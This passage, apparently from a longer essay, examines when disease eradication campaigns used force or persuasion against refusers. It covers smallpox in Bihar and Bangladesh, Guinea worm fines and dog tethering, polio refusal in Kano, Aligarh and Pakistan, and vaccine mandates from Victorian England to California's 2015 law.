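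Premise 3, that the solution fails without the refusers, was thus false for most Indians but much more plausible for people who had been close to a patient. With smallpox next door, these people were unlikely to be refusing in order to rely on other people's vaccinations, as free-riders do in the vaccination game. Some Hindus feared that vaccination would anger Shitala, the goddess associated with smallpox. Others distrusted the government. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how smallpox workers met hesitancy in communities where coercive family planning had left distrust.

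Refusing the vaccine endangered others, so Mill's harm principle applies, but it could justify either confining a contact or vaccinating him by force. By the end of 1974, according to The India Forum (2020), the Indian authorities were cordoning off every household, village or urban neighbourhood where they found smallpox. They kept the residents inside, "ostensibly fed and compensated" for lost wages, and vaccinated the contacts. Nepal adopted a similar Indian tactic in 1975, posting guards at infected houses to keep patients in and unvaccinated visitors out. In principle, a contact who refused the vaccine could have waited under guard until it was clear that he was not infected. That would still have been coercion, but it would have let people choose between the vaccine and weeks of confinement, and some might have preferred the vaccine.

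### Forced vaccination in Bihar and Bangladesh

The historian Paul Greenough documented episodes between 1973 and 1975 in which American epidemiologists working under the WHO intimidated local health officials and used coercion in the final stages of the campaign. In one of these episodes, in Bihar in 1975, health officials and police drove to a tribal family's house at midnight, broke down the door, held the family down and vaccinated them, according to the Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*.

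Greenough, in a passage that Cohen reproduces, also quotes Stanley Music, an epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh. Music's teams tried to get village headmen's approval, but a headman's authority did not extend into other people's homes. Workers pulled women and children from under beds and out of latrines. "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors and vaccinated them," Music recalled.

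Jones used force without police. He told KFF Health News that he held a woman's arm and vaccinated her while she resisted. Angry villagers knocked him to the ground, and he needed stitches. He now says he was wrong, and would have been even if nobody had hit him. People in Patna, the capital of Bihar, ran away when they saw vaccinators, so Bhakti Dastane, an Indian doctor on the programme, posted two uniformed policemen at the end of the road. She says she frightened people but never held anyone down, which is closer to volitional coercion than to the physical coercion Jones used.

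These workers believed strongly in what they were doing. They greeted one another with the slogan "zero pox" and wanted to vaccinate everyone near a case. One American later said he had been "awful in my conviction of purity of purpose" when he broke down doors and vaccinated crying women. The historian Randall Packard, quoted in the Nepali Times, says aid workers tend to feel entitled to do whatever their mission requires. This supports the predictive version of premise 5, but it concerns how people behave once they have a goal and a deadline, and a doctor with the same vaccine but no target of zero would have had less reason to break down a door.

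Greenough concluded that force and intimidation worked in the short run by helping to contain outbreaks. They also caused resentment among local health professionals and the public, and he thought they might have turned people against later vaccination campaigns. The short-run result is easy to believe, since a person vaccinated by force is still likely to become immune. The long-run effect is harder to establish. Sanjoy Bhattacharya, another historian of the campaign, told KFF Health News that villagers still remember "pink, unfriendly" people who shouted at them. But villagers with bitter memories did not necessarily refuse later vaccines, and they had other reasons to distrust officials.

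It is also unclear how often teams used force. The Nepali Times reports that coerced vaccination was uncommon in South Asia, but also that Greenough believes official reports often understated it.

### The campaign's dependence on governments

In *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, Bhattacharya (2008) used unpublished WHO papers to study the campaign in South Asia. He found that force was the exception and that WHO staff could not organise it alone, because the risk of a violent backlash was too great. They had to plan forcible vaccination campaigns carefully with South Asian politicians, soldiers, paramilitary forces and police. After eradication, almost everyone involved played down this cooperation.

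This is compatible with Greenough's evidence. An American could decide on his own to seize someone's arm, as Jones did, but only a government could provide the men to surround a village. Force could also have been rare overall but common against some groups. Bhattacharya told KFF Health News that the Adivasi, India's indigenous peoples, were among those most often vaccinated under duress. Police or paramilitaries surrounded their villages, then Indian and foreign workers went in, kicked down doors and sometimes sat on people to vaccinate them.

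The best-documented example of this cooperation is Pawapuri, a pilgrimage site in Bihar. In January 1975 a team led by an American epidemiologist found a large cluster of cases there. Several hundred Jain pilgrims, whose religious community was averse to vaccination, were arriving every day. Bhattacharya (2007), in *Struggling to a monumental triumph*, describes how the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, pressured reluctant officials. Bihar's chief secretary then arranged for Larry Brilliant, an American working for the WHO, to coordinate the response. With the central government's permission, the Bihar Military Police cordoned off affected villages and protected the staff.

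Brilliant was therefore a foreigner directing an operation in India with powers that Indian authorities had lent him. The WHO had vaccine, money and expertise, but the Indian state had most of the power over the people who refused. WHO officials had to persuade someone in government to use that power. They lobbied Gandhi directly, sometimes in breach of diplomatic protocol, and warned that India could be blamed for the failure of a worldwide campaign. When she agreed, she could push state governments into cooperating. If anyone overrode Bihar's officials, it was mainly their own national government, with foreign encouragement.

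The WHO could do little when the national government itself refused. India decided which foreign epidemiologists could enter and insisted that they work in teams of mixed nationality. At one point the health minister froze the number of international staff. India also barred foreign workers from several north-eastern territories. WHO officials had reports of active smallpox there and feared that it would spread to neighbouring countries, so they lobbied against the ban. When that failed, the WHO gave way and had to rely on the findings of Indian officials.

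The WHO's acceptance of the refusal is a counterexample to the claim that the ability to end a great harm always leads outsiders to override governments. It is weaker evidence about what a more powerful body would do, because the WHO had no army and needed India's goodwill. An organisation with the same goal and its own means of force might not have accepted the refusal.

### Acceptance without force

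The American epidemiologist William Foege thought people in Nigeria came for vaccination mainly because they trusted their leaders, and less because vaccinators had convinced them. Cohen reports this as part of a wider pattern in which winning over community leaders made it easier to win over everyone else. The account of Nigeria is Foege's own impression, however, and he helped design the strategy. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication*, criticise histories sponsored by the US Centers for Disease Control that trace the worldwide success to innovations in West and Central Africa. The Indian form of smallpox was also far deadlier than the West African one, so health workers in India may have felt more pressure to act quickly.

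Collective consent, given through a leader, also differs from individual consent. A villager who lines up because the chief told everyone to may trust the chief or may be afraid to disobey. Foege's observation does not show which motive was more common.

Bhutan relied partly on a custom that predated the campaign. When someone fell ill with smallpox, villagers moved the patient and his family some distance away. According to the WHO's official history, this practice and the remoteness of the villages kept most outbreaks small. The country had only about 25 vaccinators in 1966. Isolation by custom is milder than forced vaccination, at least for the neighbours, and it does not depend on persuading anyone to be vaccinated.

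But the Bhutanese record is unreliable. Official accounts of the mid-1960s outbreak listed 40 or 74 cases, while Bhutan's government gave an American doctor figures of about 2,000 (Bhattacharya 2013, *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*). India controlled Bhutan's foreign relations and kept WHO staff out. Some of the officials who later certified the country free of smallpox had run its surveillance programme themselves. Bhutan is therefore better evidence of how a government could exclude outsiders than of how well voluntary measures worked.

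The evidence of persuasion from Bihar itself is more detailed. Dastane met a family patriarch who thought vaccination was a curse and told his relatives not to listen to her. She spent the next day with the family without mentioning smallpox. After three or four days he asked what she wanted them to do, and she vaccinated the whole household. She said the neighbours were easier to convince once one family trusted her.

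Such patience takes a lot of staff. Jones was dealing with more than a hundred outbreaks at once, each with 20 to 25 households, or at least 2,000 households in total. If one household in twenty had refused, and persuading each had taken three days of visits, the work would have taken 300 working days. Jones could not have done that alone before the disease spread, but thirty local workers could have done it in ten days. The lack of time that seemed to justify force was therefore partly due to a lack of staff.

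The programme did recruit local people for short-term work, which *Multifaceted contributions*, an article on India's smallpox workers, describes as an important feature of the campaign. These workers knew the area and could introduce visiting teams. In south Bihar, the Tata industrial group supplied staff, vehicles and local knowledge, and an account that Cohen quotes says the area was free of smallpox within six months. That speed suggests that better organisation could achieve a lot, though it does not show that teams there avoided force.

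Some apparent refusals also had practical causes. The historian Susan Heydon, writing about Nepal, found that vaccinators often came when working people could not attend, and that officials dismissed people's concerns as superstition. In Bangladesh, vaccinators arrived during a cholera epidemic and could offer no help with it, which frustrated the people they visited. In India, district officials often exaggerated refusal rates to explain missed vaccination targets. An official who relied on those reports could easily have concluded that persuasion had failed in places where nobody had seriously tried it.

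### Would eradication have failed without force?

Donald Henderson, who directed the WHO campaign, wrote that it "might have failed" if it had begun a year earlier or later. Packard thought it succeeded only "by the thinnest of margins". Neither remark is evidence that force was decisive, because Henderson was describing periods when national programmes could not operate, and Packard was explaining how much the campaign owed to the biology of smallpox. Animals did not carry the virus, and people who recovered did not catch it again.

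The best argument that force prevented failure is political. Gandhi's support was inconsistent. The most senior official in India's health ministry questioned search and containment at a critical time, and family planning programmes competed for the same workers. If patient persuasion had taken another year, the campaign might have lost its money or its staff. But outbreaks could also strengthen support. According to Cohen, Gandhi's enthusiasm usually rose when cases did and fell when they became rare, and programme managers used the Pawapuri outbreak to win back her attention.

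The campaign also succeeded despite long delays from other causes. Its planners hoped to stop transmission in India by June 1974, but the last indigenous case came in May 1975. Nepal's programme director thought his country might have finished sooner if it had posted guards at infected houses in 1974, which suggests that weak containment slowed eradication there. When a household refused vaccination, teams could also have watched it and vaccinated more people around it. Eradication would therefore probably have succeeded without force, but later. Historians cannot be sure, because their evidence consists mostly of letters, memoirs and individual episodes. A stronger test would compare similar districts where teams did and did not use force.

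The number of deaths from a delay would have depended heavily on when it happened. If one in five patients died, the cases reported in India in 1974 imply about 38,000 deaths, or more than 3,000 a month. The 1,436 cases reported in 1975, before transmission stopped in May, imply fewer than 300 deaths, or about 65 a month. The real numbers were higher, because these rough estimates count only reported cases. In the early 1970s, fewer than 5% of actual cases were reported, although later searches found many more of them.

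A delay of a few months in 1975 might therefore have caused a few hundred more deaths if the teams had kept the disease contained. It could have caused far more if they had lost control, since reported cases in India had risen from about 20,000 in 1972 to 188,000 in 1974. Infected travellers also carried the disease abroad. In one wave of nearly 2,000 cases in Nepal, three-quarters came from the Indian states of Bihar and Uttar Pradesh.

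Permanent failure would have been much worse. The Nepali Times reported that smallpox killed about 2 million people worldwide in 1966. Someone who believed in 1975 that one more refusal might ruin the campaign could make a serious moral case for force, but would also have had to explain why a guard at the door was not enough, and take into account any later deaths among children whose parents turned vaccinators away because of how they had been treated.

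## Guinea worm and polio: how two later campaigns met refusal

The smallpox vaccine protected people after a single dose, so a minute of force could make someone immune for years. Two later eradication campaigns have lacked that advantage. Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch mainly from drinking water, has no vaccine, and polio vaccination takes several doses. Both campaigns need the same families to cooperate repeatedly, so force is less useful and any resentment it causes does more harm.

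### Ending a disease without a vaccine or a drug

The larvae of the Guinea worm live inside tiny water fleas in ponds. When someone drinks the water, the fleas die and the larvae mature and mate in the body. Over the next 10 to 14 months a fertilised female grows up to a metre long and moves to the skin, often on the leg or foot, where she comes out through a burning blister. Many sufferers put the limb in water to relieve the pain, and the worm then releases new larvae, which water fleas eat. The disease rarely kills, but *Community-based Guinea worm surveillance in Chad* puts the average loss of work at 8.5 weeks. According to Hopkins (1998) in *The Guinea worm eradication effort*, it often strikes at planting or harvest time and usually affects 30% or more of a village.

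The campaign breaks this cycle in several places. Villagers filter their drinking water through fine cloth, which catches the fleas, or draw it from a borehole well. Health workers treat ponds with the larvicide temephos (Abate). Volunteers search households every day for emerging worms and keep sufferers out of the water. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues list the conditions for counting a case as contained in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. Someone must identify the patient within 24 hours of the worm's emergence, before the patient has entered any water source. A volunteer or health worker must then treat the wound until the whole worm is out and teach the patient how to avoid contaminating water. A supervisor must confirm all this within seven days, and workers must treat any drinking water the patient may have contaminated.

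In 1986 an estimated 3.5 million people caught Guinea worm disease. That year the Carter Center, a non-profit founded by the former American president Jimmy Carter and his wife Rosalynn, took over leadership of the campaign. In 2025 there were 10 human cases, five of which health workers contained, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026). But the worm also infects animals, and the six remaining endemic countries found 684 infected animals in 2025, 91% of them dogs. WHO wrote in its summary for that year, *Dracunculiasis eradication*, that the target "still feels some distance away".

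Cash rewards help the programmes find the last cases. In 2025 the reward for reporting a human case ranged from about $34 in South Sudan to $360 in Mali. Both countries offer these sums for contained cases, which also gives sufferers a reason to stay out of ponds. National programmes investigated more than a million rumours that year, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). Unlike payments for vaccination, rewards for reporting a rare disease cost very little. Even at Mali's rate, rewards for the ten human cases of 2025 would have totalled $3,600, although investigating a million rumours costs far more.

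### Village fines and tethered dogs

CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate* describes the Guinea worm campaign as "defeating a disease through persuasion". That is mostly right, but some chiefs in Ghana also used fines. When about 10,700 cases remained worldwide, the Carter Center reported that a chief named Tahanaa had built a platform beside the village pond so people could collect water without stepping in. He fined villagers who did not use it, and the fine could be a goat. He also fined people who hid a case from the health volunteer or refused treatment.

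Other leaders did the same. Modern Ghana's *chief institutes byelaws to help eradicate guinea* reports a fine of 20,000 cedis, then a little over $2, for infected people who deliberately contaminated a water source. Health volunteers who allowed this would pay a similar amount. The head of Yendi district's administration told MyJoyOnline that the district assembly was empowering chiefs to make byelaws and impose sanctions, so the state was encouraging the practice.

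These fines are coercion, so the Guinea worm campaign did not rely on persuasion alone. But they are mild, and they mostly punish behaviour that endangers others. Soaking an infected leg in the pond puts everyone who drinks from it at risk, whereas drinking unfiltered water mainly endangers the drinker. Under Mill's harm principle, a community may forbid infected people from entering the pond, and they give up only pain relief by staying out. The fine for refusing treatment is harder to classify, since treatment helps the patient as well as the neighbours. Ghana has since eliminated the disease, but without a comparison between villages with and without fines, nobody can say how much the fines contributed.

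Force would have been hard to use on a larger scale. A team can vaccinate a struggling child in seconds, but it can't make a family filter every cup of water for a year. To prevent contamination by force alone, a government would have to guard every pond. The campaign relied on persuasion partly out of principle and partly because its methods required people's cooperation.

Treating a pond with larvicide is different, because a team could do it once a month whatever the villagers thought. A Macmillan science textbook describes a dispute in Nigeria in which women formed a human shield around a pond they regarded as sacred, because they did not want a foreign chemical in it. The team, led by Ernesto Ruiz-Tiben of the Carter Center, did not push past them. A respected general from the region, who had once led the country, assured the women that the chemical would not harm their fish and that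 their ancestors would not want them to be sick. They reluctantly let the team through. Their consent was collective, since they all drank from the same pond and no woman could have opted out alone.

In the Guinea worm campaign, the question of compulsion now arises more often over dogs than over people. Health workers ask owners in high-risk villages to keep their dogs tied up so that the animals can't eat infected fish waste or contaminate ponds. In April 2024, chiefs in Chad's Mayo-Kebbi East province signed a pledge to ensure strict compliance, which CDC's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #310* (2024) reproduces. They promised to report "any deviant behavior by animal owners" to higher authorities and to treat any untethered dog or cat over four months old as a stray. They did not specify what would happen to strays, but an owner could reasonably take this as a threat to the animal. The pledge also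 mentions a new compensation measure for tethering.

Enforcement does not seem to have been strict. In Chadian villages with recent dog infections, owners tethered 70% of eligible dogs in 2024 and only 45% in the first half of 2025, according to Hopkins and colleagues. Yet the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026) reports that the number of infected dogs in Chad fell from 1,935 in 2019 to a provisional 118 in 2025. Larvicide and safer disposal of fish waste evidently made up for the many untethered dogs. The progress may not last. In November 2026, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported a resurgence of animal infections in one Chadian province, where the authorities responded with a mission to raise awareness.

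### The polio boycott in Kano

Polio is harder to contain than smallpox because most infections go unnoticed. The virus spreads mainly through faeces, and only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. By the time a child is paralysed, the virus may have passed through hundreds of others, so vaccinating a ring of households around each patient is not enough. Campaigns offer oral vaccine to every young child in a country, several times a year. Some children could go unvaccinated without affecting the outcome, but health workers can't tell which ones.

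In 2003 several state governments in northern Nigeria stopped polio vaccination, and Kano was the last to resume it. Some Muslim leaders there claimed that Western countries had contaminated the vaccine with HIV or with hormones to make girls infertile. The claims were false, but people in Kano had reasons for distrust. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on children in the city, and families later sued, saying they had not given proper consent. The sociologist Ayodele Jegede, in *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (2007), adds that people wondered why strangers brought free polio drops to the door when clinics lacked basic medicines. Politics also contributed, since Kano's governor belonged to a party opposed to the president, a Christian from the south.

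The federal government declared the vaccine safe, but this persuaded few people who already distrusted it. Nigerian officials and Muslim leaders then arranged for laboratories abroad to test the vaccine, while foreign diplomats and Islamic organisations urged Kano to reconsider. Kano agreed to use vaccine made in Indonesia, a Muslim-majority country, and resumed vaccination in July 2004. This vaccine was medically equivalent to the one Kano had refused, but the negotiators had changed who vouched for it, which did far less harm than a confrontation would have.

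The delay still left some children paralysed who would have been safe if Kano had continued vaccinating. Reported polio cases in Nigeria more than doubled between 2003 and 2004. Virus from northern Nigeria reached more than a dozen countries that had already stopped transmission, and in 2005 it caused an outbreak in Indonesia. The boycott was not the only cause, because vaccination in the north had been poor before it began and remained poor for years afterwards.

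Under the harm principle, Nigeria's president had a strong case for overriding Kano's state government, since its officials were exposing other people's children to the virus and keeping the vaccine from parents who wanted it. He could have tried to offer the vaccine at federal clinics. This would have been milder than sending police from door to door, because it would have overridden the state government but no parent. But a national campaign needed thousands of local staff and the goodwill of millions of parents, and an intervention from the capital might have confirmed the rumours. Negotiation probably did better than force would have, although nobody can know how many cases a faster settlement would have prevented.

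Kano is one of the clearest counterexamples to the prediction that whoever can end a disease will override a local government. Its refusal threatened a worldwide campaign, and the federal government had police and soldiers, but the people running the campaign negotiated. Persuasion worked, so the case does not refute the weaker claim that force follows once persuasion has failed. Nigeria recorded its last case of wild polio in 2016.

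### How India reduced refusal in Uttar Pradesh

In India it was families who refused the polio drops. *Partition and Poliomyelitis* (Hussain, McGarvey and Fruzzetti, 2015) reports that in 2006 Muslims made up 16% of the population in the affected states but 70% of polio cases. A Muslim there was therefore about twelve times as likely as a non-Muslim to have the disease. Newspapers blamed ignorance and a rumour that the drops were a plot to sterilise Muslim children.

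Hussain and colleagues spent four months of 2009 in Aligarh, a city in the state of Uttar Pradesh that had been the source of most of India's polio cases in 2003. They interviewed 80 families and 27 people involved in the programme, and followed vaccination teams on return visits to families who had refused. Fears of sterilisation, which dated partly from the government's coercive family planning drive of 1976–1977, made the voluntary vaccination programme harder. During that drive, officials in the village of Uttawar, in Haryana, had dragged young Muslim men from their homes at night and told them to accept sterilisation or face weapons charges.

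Refusal explained only part of the gap. After repeated riots, most poor Muslims in Aligarh lived in segregated neighbourhoods that the authorities had neglected. Poor living conditions, including bad drainage, helped the virus spread and made the oral vaccine less effective, so a child could take the drops several times and still catch polio. Forcing the vaccine on every remaining family would not have improved those conditions.

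The programme tried to become more trustworthy and useful. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, ran a network of community mobilisers who talked to families and local leaders about the vaccine. Clerics announced vaccination days from mosques and told parents that Islam permitted the drops. Aligarh Muslim University ran children's clinics with support from UNICEF and the service organisation Rotary International, so that the programme offered families more than a vaccine many had not asked for.

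India's last case of wild polio came in January 2011. The interviews in Aligarh are good evidence of why families refused, but not of how much each measure changed their minds. India also introduced an improved oral vaccine in 2010, which would have reduced cases even if refusal had stayed the same. Still, India eliminated polio from some of its most distrustful neighbourhoods mainly by persuasion, despite its recent history of forced sterilisation and forced smallpox vaccination.

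The teams doing this persuasion kept records of "resistant" families and came back in round after round, sometimes with medical interns. A mother who agrees on the sixth visit may have changed her mind, or she may only want the visits to stop. Repeated visits are not coercion if the family loses nothing by refusing, but they put more pressure on the family than the word "voluntary" suggests.

### Arrests, attacks and a sham campaign in Pakistan

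Pakistan and Afghanistan are the only countries where wild polio is still endemic. Pakistan reported 74 cases in 2024 and 31 in 2025. It had reported ten in 2026 by late November, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, ten cases imply about 2,000 infections.

Some Pakistani officials have coerced parents who refused the polio vaccine. In early 2015 police in Peshawar, in the north-west, arrested several hundred people for refusing the vaccine, and released them once they promised to accept it. In 2023 the southern province of Sindh passed a law under which a parent who refuses can go to prison for up to a month. These measures support the prediction that officials turn to force when refusal continues.

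Whether the arrests helped is much less certain. Pakistan's polio cases fell from 306 in 2014 to 54 in 2015, but an army offensive could by itself explain much of the fall. It began in June 2014 in North Waziristan, a district where militants had banned polio vaccination for two years. Hundreds of thousands of people fled, and health workers could vaccinate their children for the first time since the ban. An arrested parent may also accept one dose to get out of jail, then hide the child during the next vaccination round.

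Outsiders had made refusal worse. In 2011 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, hoping to find Osama bin Laden by obtaining DNA from children in his house. Newspapers exposed the scheme that July, and the Taliban used it to argue that vaccinators were spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, compared Pakistani districts before and after the disclosure. Childhood vaccination fell more in districts where more people voted for Islamist parties, and where people were probably more receptive to the Taliban's message. The study can't fully separate the effect of the CIA's scheme from that of the propaganda, which drew on a real event. In 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

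Militants have since killed many vaccinators and the police who guard them, and the attacks continue. UA.News' *Pakistan records seven wild poliovirus cases since start of 2026* (2026) reports that two police officers protecting a team died in Balochistan in September 2026. An armed escort may keep a health worker alive, but it can also make a voluntary visit feel like a raid, particularly to parents who know that police have arrested people for refusing.

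There is experimental evidence that milder methods work in such places. In *Community engagement and integrated health and polio immunisation campaigns in conflict-affected areas of Pakistan*, Habib, Soofi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned several hundred areas to three groups. The first received ordinary polio campaigns. The second also received community outreach and camps offering general care for mothers and children, and the third received all of this plus injected polio vaccine at the camps. Coverage with the oral vaccine reached 75% in the first group, 82% in the second and 84% in the third. The results do not show how many of the additional children came from families that had refused the vaccine and how many from families that vaccinators had missed. Even in the third group, about 16% of children did not receive the oral vaccine.

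### Refusal, insecurity and lack of access

Reports of "missed children" can combine children whose parents refused, children whom a team failed to visit, and children whom no team could safely reach. Threatening parents can affect only the first group. In May 2026, Khan's *Pakistan 'reports' two new polio cases in 2026* (2026) reported that two of the country's first three cases that year came from Jani Khel in Bannu district and Gariom in North Waziristan. It was too dangerous for vaccinators to work in either area. One child was five months old and the other was two years old (Geo News, *Two new polio cases reported in KP, 2026 tally jumps to three*, 2026). Their parents may have wanted or opposed the vaccine, but no campaign had been able to offer it to them at home.

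Seven of Pakistan's first nine polio cases in 2026 were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026), which also lists misinformation and refusals among the programme's long-standing problems. Punjab, the most populous province, had reported none by October. Militants restrict vaccinators' movements in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, so the concentration of cases there also suggests that refusal alone does not sustain the virus. But refusal and insecurity reinforce each other, because militants who threaten health workers also tell parents to turn them away.

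The Guinea worm campaign has the same problem, though it meets little refusal. In 2025, health workers in Mali could reach only 76% of the places where the worm is endemic, down from 89% the year before. The Carter Center has asked for "150 Days of Safety" in four districts during the peak season. The request has a precedent in Sudan, where Jimmy Carter negotiated a ceasefire in 1995 so that health workers could reach villages in the war zone. In what is now South Sudan, programmes counted 20,583 cases in the year after the 2005 peace agreement and only 45 in total from 2015 to 2025. Peace was not the only reason for the decline, but fines or byelaws could not have replaced it.

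A government can use soldiers to open a closed district, as Pakistan did in 2014. This uses force against armed groups who keep a remedy from other people, and anyone who defends it has to count the deaths and displacement that a military offensive causes. It needs a different justification from holding down a child whose parents have refused vaccination. These two uses of force are easy to confuse when an official blames persistent polio on stubborn families, since arresting a father in Peshawar is much easier than making Jani Khel safe for a vaccinator.

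## Vaccine mandates in democracies: why they are adopted, what they achieve and why some are withdrawn

Few governments arrest parents who refuse a vaccine, as police did in Peshawar. Governments that compel vaccination usually rely on a mandate, a legal requirement backed by a penalty or by loss of access, such as exclusion from school. A parent can refuse and accept the consequence, so a mandate is volitional coercion, unlike the forced vaccinations in Bihar. Attwell and Navin (2019), in *Childhood Vaccination Mandates*, warn against treating mandatory vaccination as a single policy. One law may cover four vaccines and exempt anyone who fills in a form, while another may cover eleven and exempt only children with a medical reason.

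### Compulsion and its repeal in England

England was the first Western nation to make smallpox vaccination free, universal and compulsory, according to *COVID-19 Compulsory Vaccination* (Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues, 2022). In 1840 Parliament made the vaccine free and banned variolation, an older and riskier practice of deliberately infecting people with smallpox. In 1853 it required parents to vaccinate infants within three months of birth or pay a fine, and in 1867 it increased the penalties.

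After 1867, magistrates could fine the same parents repeatedly until the child turned 14. A wealthy family could pay the fines and keep refusing vaccination. A labourer who couldn't pay might lose his furniture or go to prison, so the same law was much more coercive for the poor.

Resistance was strongest in Leicester, a manufacturing town where magistrates heard more than a thousand prosecutions in 1881. Tens of thousands of people marched there against the law in 1885, and local officials soon stopped enforcing it. The town relied instead on finding cases quickly, moving patients to an isolation hospital, quarantining their contacts and disinfecting their homes. By the 1890s most Leicester infants were unvaccinated, and many doctors predicted disaster. When smallpox returned in 1892, the town had a few hundred cases and about 20 deaths in a population of roughly 180,000.

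Leicester's success shows that a milder policy could keep an outbreak small. Isolation restricted the freedom of patients and their contacts for a few weeks, whereas under the national law every parent who objected to vaccination risked punishment. Vaccination may still have been necessary, since many adults in Leicester had been vaccinated as children and the hospital staff who nursed the patients had also been vaccinated. Smallpox workers in India later relied on the same quick detection and isolation, and vaccinated people around each case.

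After a seven-year inquiry, a royal commission concluded in 1896 that vaccination protected people, but it recommended ending repeated penalties for refusal. In 1898 Parliament exempted parents who could satisfy magistrates that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm their child. Magistrates granted more than 200,000 exemptions by the end of that year. The same Act replaced arm-to-arm vaccination, which could spread syphilis between children, with a safer vaccine made from calves. Parliament therefore relaxed compulsion as the vaccine improved, the opposite of what we would expect if greater power to end disease led to coercion.

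From 1907 a parent needed only to sign a declaration to refuse, and in 1946 Parliament abolished compulsory smallpox vaccination. By then the disease had stopped spreading in Britain, although for decades a large share of infants had not been vaccinated. Premise 3, that the solution fails without the refusers, was therefore false for English smallpox once health officials could find and isolate cases. Colgrove (2023), in *Coercion and Its Discontents*, traces the modern anti-vaccination movement to the British laws that fined parents for refusing.

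### Jacobson and the American school requirement

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused, and a court fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the fine 7–2. The majority held that a state may place reasonable limits on liberty to protect the public from an epidemic. The Court did not have to decide whether officials could have vaccinated Jacobson by force, because nobody had tried.

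American courts later applied the ruling to different policies. In 1922 the Supreme Court let a Texas city keep an unvaccinated girl out of school even though there was no outbreak. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), it cited *Jacobson*, a case about a $5 fine, in upholding the forced sterilisation of a woman in a Virginia institution. Once a court accepts mild coercion for the public good, it may accept harsher coercion more easily, although nothing in the 1905 ruling required the 1927 one.

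### Why governments tighten childhood mandates

Italy, France, Australia and California made their childhood vaccination laws stricter between 2015 and 2017. To find out why, Attwell and Hannah interviewed officials, experts and campaigners in all four places and studied laws, policy papers and news reports. Their explanation, in *Convergence on Coercion* (2022), is probably the closest thing to an empirical theory of premise 5, the step from capacity to force.

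They distinguish functional pressure, which arises when the vaccination system itself seems to be failing, from political pressure, which comes from campaigners, the media and voters. The four governments faced different mixtures of the two. Attwell and Hannah give the following figures for the period just before each law took effect, where MMR is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella:

| Place and year of law | Coverage beforehand | Trend | Main pressure |
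|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2017 | 85% for MMR (2015) | Falling, with a rise in 2016 | Functional |
| France, 2017 | 90.5% for MMR (2015) | Stable | Functional |
| Australia, 2015 | 92% up to date at age five (2014) | Rising | Political |
| California, 2015 | 92.8% up to date at school entry (2015–16) | Rising | Political |

Italy had long required four vaccines for school, but in 1999 a court ruled that the right to education came first. Fines were then the only penalty, and officials seldom enforced them. From 2012 several court decisions linked vaccines to autism, a connection that research does not support, and MMR coverage fell. After a measles outbreak with 5,408 cases in 2017, the government made ten vaccines compulsory, including MMR, and again barred unvaccinated children from nurseries.

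A lawsuit by parents helped bring about France's stricter vaccine law. France required three vaccines, but manufacturers sold them only in combination with others that were supposed to be voluntary, and the parents objected. In early 2017 France's highest administrative court gave the government six months to supply the three vaccines separately or change the law. The government could have made every vaccine voluntary, but it required eleven instead, partly because research suggested that disadvantaged families would stop vaccinating if vaccination were no longer mandatory.

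Australia tightened its vaccination rules without a crisis. Parents had been able to refuse vaccines by registering a conscientious objection after counselling, and national coverage was high and rising. But government figures published in 2013 showed that coverage was as low as 50% in some places. Claire Harvey, an editor at the *Sunday Telegraph*, had been shocked that day-care centres banned peanuts but admitted unvaccinated children. She wrote or commissioned more than 35 articles, and in 2015 the government abolished conscientious objection under her slogan, "No Jab, No Pay". Families who still refused lost cash benefits and childcare subsidies.

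In California, campaigners against personal-belief exemptions from vaccination got little response from politicians until a measles outbreak began at Disneyland in December 2014. Parents then collected 20,000 signatures against the exemptions. Richard Pan, a state senator and doctor, held back his bill until he had parents to be its public face and evidence that measles was spreading among unvaccinated Californians.

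Premise 4 requires governments to have exhausted milder means, and none of these governments clearly had. California had made exemptions harder to get in 2012 by requiring parents to talk to a health professional first, and coverage was rising when legislators abolished the exemptions. Attwell and Hannah report that all four places lacked the political will for large-scale public information campaigns. Mandates were attractive because they were quick and cheap. The Australian government even expected to save A$508 million over five years by withholding benefits from refusers.

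The theory also gives capacity a small role, because the vaccines had existed for decades and what changed was the politics of refusal. But Attwell and Hannah chose their four governments because all had become more coercive, so their study cannot show how often a government under similar pressure does not. They acknowledge that researchers should also study places where the law did not become stricter.

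MacDonald, Dubé and Comeau (2022), in *Vaccines, Politics and Mandates*, reply that the study leaves out what the new laws achieved and whether they survived political changes. Colgrove agrees that mandates cost little money but expects them to face growing political opposition through lawsuits and legislative battles.

In *More Convergence on Coercion*, a response to these and other commentaries, Attwell and Hannah (2026) treat the Covid-19 mandates as a second wave that fits their theory. Several governments in South-East Asia called Covid vaccination voluntary while limiting where unvaccinated people could work and travel. Attwell and Hannah predict that governments "will undoubtedly use these instruments again". This supports the argument that force is likely, though the prediction is about governments in general, not every government with a vaccine.

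Sweden and Portugal do not require childhood vaccines, yet for years at least 95% of young children in both countries have received a first dose of MMR. They may not need a mandate because people there trust their health services, so Italy could not necessarily have copied them in 2017. The United Kingdom also relies on persuasion. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* notes that the UK discussed mandates and rejected them. But MMR coverage there has since stayed well below 95%, and the country has lost its measles-elimination status.

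### How much the childhood laws raised coverage

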